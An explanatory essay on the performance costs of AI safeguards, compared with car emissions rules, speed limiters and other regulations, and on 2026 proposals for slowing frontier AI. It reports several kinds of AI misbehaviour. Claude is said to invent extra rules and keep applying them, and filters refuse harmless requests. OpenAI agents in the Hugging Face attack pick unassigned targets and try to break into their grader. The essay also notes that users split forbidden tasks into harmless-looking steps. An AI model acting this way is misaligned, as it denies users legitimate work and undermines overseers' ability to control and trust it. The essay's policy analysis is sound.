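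Users remained suspicious after the measure ended. In November some accused Claude of sabotaging their AI research, and the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano built a tool called DoNotSabotage that stops work from going to Claude. Arbus denied that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage anything. He blamed some of the trouble on overcaution, in which the model makes up extra rules during a long task and keeps applying them after they stop being useful. Some users quoted Claude's apologies as proof of sabotage, but this was weak evidence because chatbots often apologise for correct decisions. Still, a company that has secretly degraded its product will find it harder to persuade customers that the next bad answer is an ordinary error.

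The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) reports that the Gemini app's rating in Google's app store fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars after an update in late August. Users complained that it refused harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document. The website exists to document the harms of AI. Angry users are also more likely to leave reviews, so the drop is better evidence of annoyance than of people leaving. Schirano's tool is the clearest sign of switching, but it shows only that one determined customer took the trouble.

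Developers responded by making the filters more precise. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60 percent in cybersecurity and 40 percent in biology. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. If so, more than half of the earlier blocks were not needed for that protection.

Developers offered verified customers the full model, so a legitimate security firm can recover the intentionally removed performance without tampering. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the rate at which his team found flaws compared with Mythos 5.1, so access is useful to those who qualify. But access depends on the developer's judgement. In September Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026),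 so a competent security firm elsewhere had to use Fable or another company's product. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days to detect misuse, which could deter firms that do not let suppliers store their data.

OpenAI copied the general arrangement rather than advertising an unrestricted model to win over frustrated customers, and it sold Astra partly on the claim that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. By November it also had a model called GPT-6 Cyber that could find and exploit security flaws, according to a headline alongside Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Fear of being blamed for a serious attack probably restrains both companies as much as any rule. Developers who publish their models' weights face different incentives.

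### Converting a penalty into a delay

A score penalty means little to someone choosing a policy, but progress in AI is fast enough to express it as time. If a safeguard lowers a model's score by $\Delta$ points on an index whose best score rises by $r$ points a year, the safeguarded model is as good as the best model was

$$t = 52 \times \frac{\Delta}{r}$$

weeks earlier. Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year. A penalty of 3 points then costs about eleven weeks.

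| Penalty | Delay if the index rises 14 points a year | Delay if it rises 7 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 3 points | 11 weeks | 22 weeks |
| 5 points | 19 weeks | 37 weeks |

A given performance penalty sets a model back by less time when the field moves faster. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 13.8 points higher than Fable 5 had about twelve weeks earlier. At that pace, the 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 equals a little over four weeks of progress, or up to nine weeks given the margin of error.

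The same arithmetic applies to the lead over open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run them. People can remove the safeguards on such models, and the developer cannot prevent this or withdraw the model. If the best closed models are four months ahead and the index rises by 14 points a year, the lead equals 4.7 points. A closed model whose safeguards lower its score by 5 points would then score slightly below the best open one. With a six-month lead, equal to 7 points, the closed model would still score higher, so the result depends on the length of the lead, which is uncertain.

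The safeguards caused a larger setback in security work than the average suggests. They set Fable 5.1 back a few weeks on general technical work, but it passed blocked security tasks to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale when Fable 5 came out in June. Fable 5.2 still did this in November, so the delay on those tasks had reached at least five months. If closed models' lead over open-weight models were four months in security work too, the best open model of November would match the best closed model of July, which was better at hacking than Opus 4.8. Defenders who followed the rules would then have a weaker model for security work than anyone who downloaded the open one. The real lead in security may be longer, and it matters more for this question than the lead on a general index.

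The calculation has other weaknesses. It treats progress as smooth, although scores jump when a company releases a new model. It assumes that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale and that customers care about points, when many of them care about whether the model can do one particular task. It also uses an index of published scores, which some developers measure with the safeguards off.

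The formula describes a one-time penalty. A developer that loses 3 points this year and then improves as fast as its rivals stays eleven weeks behind. But a safeguard that slows research makes the gap grow. If one developer spends a tenth of its effort on safety measures that add nothing to its score, and so improves by 12.6 points a year while its rivals improve by 14, it will be 4.2 points, or about sixteen weeks, behind after three years.

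## How far the regulated cases apply to AI

Each of the six older rules resembles AI safeguards in some way, and none resembles them in every way.

| Case | Kind of loss | Whom it covered | Could users undo it? | Who gained | What happened to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American emissions standards, 1970s | Incidental | Every new car sold in the country | Partly, by altering the engine | Everyone who breathed the air | Limits tightened, and engineers restored the power |
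| American 55 mph limit | Intended | All drivers | Yes, with the accelerator | All road users, drivers included | Congress relaxed it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995 |
| European truck speed limiters | Intended | Goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes | Only by tampering | Mostly other road users | In force, with an exemption for some electric vans under negotiation |
| American diesel derates | Deliberate, to force repairs | Most new diesel trucks since 2010 | Only by illegally removing the emissions system | Everyone who breathes the air | The EPA eased it in 2025 and proposed abolition on new engines in 2026 |
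| American supersonic ban | Intended in effect, although the boom was the hazard | All civil aircraft | No | People under the flight path | In force, but the FAA proposed a limit on booms instead in 2026 |
| Japanese engine power limit | Intended | Japanese carmakers, in their home market | Makers understated their engines' power | Unclear | The industry dropped it in 2004 |
| AI safeguards | Both kinds | Mostly the developer that chose them | Hard on hosted models, easy on open-weight ones | Mostly third parties | Mostly voluntary, with legislation under discussion |

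The American government forced some safeguards on AI developers in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged its capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's models.

People were writing about what developers might have to give up for AI safety long before developers gave up much. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the modelled danger grows with the number of teams and how badly each wants the others to lose. In a 2019 talk, the researcher Paul Christiano described two ways to deal with the alignment tax, meaning what is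 given up to make AI aligned: reduce it through research or get people to accept it. American carmakers eventually eliminated most of the performance loss that came with regulation, while European hauliers still bear theirs.

### Can engineers separate the ability from the harm?

Carmakers recovered the engine power they had lost because a catalyst could remove the pollution without reducing power. Some of the performance penalties from AI safety measures look similar, such as the blocks that Anthropic says it removed from Fable 5.2 without weakening protection.

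| Penalty | What could restore the performance | Would the harm return? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | More precise filters | No |
| Reasoning skill lost in safety training | Better training methods | Probably not |
| Computing power spent on monitoring | Cheaper monitors | No |
| Readable reasoning kept at some cost | Another reliable way to check for misbehaviour | Only if the check fails |
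| Writing of exploits refused | Access for vetted customers | Yes, if one of them misuses it |

The last row is different because the useful output and the harmful output can be the same file. A defender writes an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious enough to fix, and an attacker could run that exploit unchanged. A more precise filter cannot separate the two uses by examining the file. They differ only in who is asking and which system they are working on, which is what vetting checks. The Japanese speed limiter similarly depended on context, since drivers could switch it off only at a racetrack. But it is easier to confirm that a car is at a racetrack than that a customer is honest, and an attacker can steal a vetted firm's account.

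An intended loss of performance might still shrink if the world becomes better protected. Better brakes would weaken the case for a truck speed limit, and better-defended software would weaken the case for AI models refusing to write exploits. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and that its own models did much of the finding. If other companies did the same, a public model that writes exploits would have fewer targets. This argument is weaker for biology, because nobody can distribute a patch for the human immune system in a day, as a company can for software. Even for software, it holds only if firms patch old flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

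The pace of AI development is harder to classify. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI is speeding up its own development and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He treats speed as the hazard, so slowing down is an intended loss, like the 55 mph limit. But he wants the delay so that researchers can improve alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and test models better. If they succeed, developers could safely go faster, which would make the loss more like the loss of speed in supersonic planes before engineers learned to fly them without a boom on the ground.

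### Can a rule bind every rival?

European truck limiters cost each haulier little because its competitors used the same roads under the same limit. The best argument that AI rules could work this way is that few companies can train the most capable models. An American law could also apply to any frontier model sold in the United States, wherever its developer is based, just as American emissions standards covered Hondas as well as Fords.

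Some of those companies already say they would accept a common limit. According to Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

Not all of their companies slowed down, though. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's plans, points out that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic also launched products in that period, but has since paused general releases of new frontier models. A company can sincerely want a limit on everyone and still see no reason to obey it alone, just as many American drivers supported the 55 mph limit but drove at 60.

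A law that covers every model sold in the United States would protect American developers from losing American customers, but it would not stop harm from models run abroad. Unlike a car, which pollutes the air where it is driven, a model running in another country can attack computers in Los Angeles. The regulator would therefore also need authority over developers who sell nothing in the United States.

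Amodei proposes slowing those rivals by other means. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants chip export controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres alongside any domestic rules. None of the six older rules came with a measure to slow competitors outside its reach. If the controls work, American developers can slow down and keep their lead, but if they fail, the domestic rules will hold back American firms and not Chinese ones.

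Open-weight models are the closest substitute that the rule doesn't cover. Willison, the programmer who had written about Fable's hidden limits, quoted Anthropic as saying that it had never advocated banning them. It did want action against "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains a model on large quantities of another model's answers. Distillation lets a firm the rule doesn't cover copy some of the performance that regulated firms have paid to develop, so regulators have a reason to police it even if they leave open-weight models alone.

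A law could stop an American company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or prevent a foreign company from publishing its own. In the 1970s a buyer could avoid the new emissions standards by keeping an old car, but old cars wore out. A downloaded model does not wear out, so people who kept it for harmful purposes can go on using it, even as better models make it less attractive and defences against it improve.

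### Limits that someone can undo

Users would find it harder to remove a safeguard from a hosted model than drivers did to remove a catalytic converter, because the model runs on the developer's computers. When someone finds a way round a filter, the developer can change it for everybody at once, whereas the EPA had to look for offending muffler shops one at a time.

With an open-weight model, the user has the advantage, because they hold the whole model and can retrain it in private. A thief who copied the weights of a closed model would have the same advantage. Anthropic gave the risk of such theft as one reason for delaying its next model, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers. Even with a hosted model, a patient user can split a forbidden task into steps that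 each look harmless.

Developers can evade limits too, as Japanese carmakers did when they advertised 276 horsepower for cars that had more. If governments or companies agree to limit the pace of development, someone has to check that nobody is secretly training a better model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, so only the company knows whether the date slipped. The article concedes that a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, and Anthropic's prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month.

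Amodei's remedy is to place outside evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees, as bank regulators sometimes do with supervisors. The evaluators would serve the same purpose as the tachograph in a European truck. How much the public learns depends on what they may publish. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would have shown other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the public has to trust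 METR's account of evidence it cannot see.

Unlike a truck, an AI system can also get around its own limits. In the Hugging Face attack, which Amodei gives as his second reason for slowing down, OpenAI's agents chose targets that nobody had assigned and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Inspectors in the 1970s had to watch owners and garages, but an AI developer also has to watch the product itself, which gets harder as the product becomes more capable.

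### Does a lost capability compound?

A speed limiter reduces the distance a truck covers by about the same amount every day, and the lost distance doesn't make the truck slower later. AI could be different, because developers use their models to build the next ones. A developer with a weaker model might do research more slowly and fall further behind.

METR's investigation gives the most direct evidence for this loop. Its researchers worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks from August to October, saw scores from unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace was 1.9 times as fast on the company's index of test scores, with a 95 percent confidence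 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, then on those figures AI accounts for about 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the company would be working at about 1.18 times the old pace. By this rough estimate, a developer that gave up AI assistance entirely would fall about four and a half months behind an identical rival in a year. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so this would usually be enough to lose the lead.

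Few safeguards slow a developer nearly that much. If a safeguard took away a tenth of the help that researchers get from AI, the developer would lose about two weeks a year by the same arithmetic. Filters on the public version of a model might not slow its developer at all, because the developer's own researchers can work with an internal version. The Indian Express reports that unreleased models produced the speed-up that METR measured.

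The word "compound" also needs some care. Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how capable a developer's current model is,

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = f(C)$$

where $C$ is capability and $f$ rises with it. A one-time setback of $\tau$ weeks then puts the developer on the same path as its rival, $\tau$ weeks later. It passes through every level of capability at the speed its rival had there, so it stays $\tau$ weeks behind. The gap in points is roughly

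$$\tau \times f(C)$$

and this does grow as progress accelerates. If the index rises twice as fast, the same number of weeks is worth twice as many points. The lost time compounds only if the penalty recurs with each new model, or if the leader uses its extra weeks to win customers, staff and chips that the other developer would have had. A carmaker with a weak engine could lose research money to its rivals in that way too, only more slowly.

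There are good reasons to doubt the size of METR's estimate. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself cautioned that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Researchers were mostly using AI as an assistant.

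Public information also shows much less acceleration than internal data. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The case for a faster pace depends on models that outsiders cannot test. However, he reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one prominent forecaster had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Researchers who expected a small effect and found a large one are less likely to have been misled by wishful thinking.

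METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

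Forcing developers to wait before using a new AI model to build its successor would slow progress less than the length of the wait suggests. Amodei proposes requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months in all, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during each wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one.

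The estimated delay of 126 days comes from a simulation that assumes a fast take-off, so the exact number is not very reliable. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If Chinese developers lost no time, the delay would use up about a third to two-thirds of that lead. The lead could therefore outlast one delay of this length, but perhaps not the effect of a stricter rule. The delay is also much shorter than the "extra year or two" Amodei hoped for in September, which suggests the rule would not add much safety.

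### Who wants a weaker product?

Phil Myers argued in 1970 that a car buyer would not voluntarily pay for cleaner air that other people would breathe. AI buyers are in much the same position when a safeguard prevents an attack on somebody else. If Fable blocks a security consultant's request, the consultant bears the whole inconvenience, while a hospital that escapes an attack because of the safeguard never learns of it.

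The comparison is weaker for safeguards that protect the customer. A company that lets an AI agent into its accounts wants the agent to stay within its authority, and would probably accept a slower agent to get that. Similarly, some large American carriers chose to fit speed limiters to their heavy trucks to save fuel.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes that firms also gain in less obvious ways. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practice attracts staff and its rivals then copy it. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but sees two faults. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety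 practices whether or not they care about them. And a company that must lead to set an example also pushes everyone else to build powerful AI faster.

It is unclear how investors view AI safety measures. Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the price rose by 7 or 8 percent on 30 November, the day it announced a delay to its next model. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its indexes, so the rise is weak evidence of investors' views on safety. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

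A little algebra shows how far a shared rule could help. Let $B$ be the total benefit of a safeguard and $s$ the share of it that reaches the developer and its customers. Let $c$ be the cost of the weaker product itself and $\ell$ the business that the developer loses to rivals that have no such safeguard. The developer will adopt the safeguard alone only if

$$sB > c + \ell$$

A rule that binds every rival removes $\ell$, so the developer would support it if $sB > c$. Society as a whole should want it if $B > c$.

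Suppose a safeguard's benefit is 100, of which 10 reaches the developer and its customers, and the developer would lose 20 to rivals if it acted alone. If the safeguard also reduces the product's value by 6, the developer will refuse to act alone, because the 10 gained is less than the 26 lost, but will gladly accept a rule for everyone. If the safeguard reduces the product's value by 15, the developer will oppose even a universal rule, although the rule would do far more good than harm overall. Companies' enthusiasm for coordination is therefore a guide only to the safeguards that take little value from the product. Carmakers in the 1970s fought limits that applied to all of them.

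Liability law can raise $s$ by making developers pay for harm to outsiders. Amodei wants to keep it, and says that obeying an AI law should not excuse a company that failed to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability would be enough on its own. A court can make a company pay for one break-in only if it can trace the attack to the company's model, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes that Amodei fears.

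### Proposals to make every developer pay

The idea of a coordinated slowdown has spread from outsiders to company heads in about three years. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about the risks of powerful models from the weak ones that existed then. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a prohibition on superintelligence and collected over 50,000 signatures, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

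Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to stop development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the terms above, $\ell$ had become too large. Such a pledge is hardest to keep when rivals are close behind, which is also when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

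In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI research. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had.

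*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compares AI to motor racing. When officials wave a yellow flag, every driver slows down behind a safety car and nobody may overtake. Siegler noted in August that AI had no formal agreement like this. The flag works because it keeps the order of the race, so the leader does not fall behind by obeying. A rule for AI would have to be just as neutral, but any start date would suit some companies better than others.

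Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators immediately, developers in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that the second step might need limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Japanese horsepower agreement was the kind of deal between competitors that antitrust authorities dislike. Even when companies meet to agree on safety, they may use the talks to protect their profits.

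Later that month, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described it as a commitment to internal controls and outside auditors. Like the Japanese agreement, it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditors are an improvement, because nobody checked the engines under the Japanese agreement.

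On 30 November Amodei called for a law that would cover only companies at or near the frontier and require them to assess risks whenever they begin to train or use a new model internally. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model's release or training. The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it. States could set stricter rules in most areas. Anthropic meanwhile adopted a 14-day wait that exempted safety research, and postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic might extend it. Smaller experiments continued, so the delay set the company back by less than the full six weeks.

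OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It argues for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and for thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. The company said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that shared standards would stop careful developers from losing out.

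| Proposal | Who would give something up | What they would give up | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Everyone | Superintelligence | Not settled |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing until the tools exist | Developing the checks is the purpose |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Some freedom from scrutiny | Outside auditors, with no legal force |
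| Anthropic's own steps, November 2026 | Anthropic | Two weeks' use of each new frontier model, and a training delay | Embedded evaluators |
| Amodei's proposed law | Frontier developers under American law | 60 to 90 days' use for capability research | Licensed testers and embedded evaluators |
| OpenAI's shared standards | Every frontier developer | Progress beyond a threshold until safeguards are ready | A common measure of capability |

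The waiting period and the thresholds differ in the same way as the FAA's speed ban and its proposed limit on sonic booms. A waiting period is easy to state, and checking compliance takes only the dates and an observer inside the company. But it applies equally to a developer with excellent safeguards and one with none, so it gives neither a reason to improve. A threshold rewards a developer that can prove its model safe, but it needs a measure of safety that people trust, which the FAA lacked for booms in 1973.

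OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$th word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a lower figure is better. The measure is cheap and hard to fake on text that the model has never seen. But developers also improve models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and this can make a model a much better hacker with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could miss that gain, as a limit on a boom's peak pressure misses how abruptly the pressure rises.

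OpenAI has also begun publishing its perplexity scores over time, despite their commercial sensitivity. In the 2013 model of an AI race, danger rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is slightly behind may cut its precautions to catch up. The information becomes useful once a rule limits how far any team may go, since regulators need it to enforce the limit. Publishing the figures before such a rule exists could therefore make the race more dangerous if no rule follows.

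### Who opposes a slowdown

Huang and Trump both rejected Amodei's call in September. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, so Congress would have to go further than the White House to pass the kind of law Amodei wants.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan concentrates power. Freedom Bunker quotes his argument that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Le Pogam also says that rules for companies with large legal teams let established firms write the terms and shut out newcomers. The older cases give this some support, since large American truck fleets asked for speed limiters that would mainly have slowed their rivals. But the proposed law would exempt smaller companies, so it would not hold back a start-up until it neared the frontier.

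Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Amodei has asked for far too little. He had compared the industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He wants the car to stop, and first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after the November essay. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each would total 84 days, and Gould and Bostock's result suggests that the real delay would be even shorter.

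His comparison assumes that the cliff is near and that nobody can see it. Amodei thinks today's models let researchers see more of the danger than they could in 2023, and that stopping would hand the lead to authoritarian states. They disagree about facts that regulators never had to settle to set a speed limit. The committee that studied the 55 mph limit could count deaths each year and argue about the cause, whereas an AI regulator would have to decide how long a wait should be when the harm it was meant to prevent had not yet happened.

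Political change is a more ordinary threat to such a rule. After a new administration arrived, the EPA went from easing derates to proposing to abolish them in less than a year. Amodei's plan would offer some protection if Congress wrote the 60-day minimum into the law and allowed the agency to lengthen it but not shorten it.
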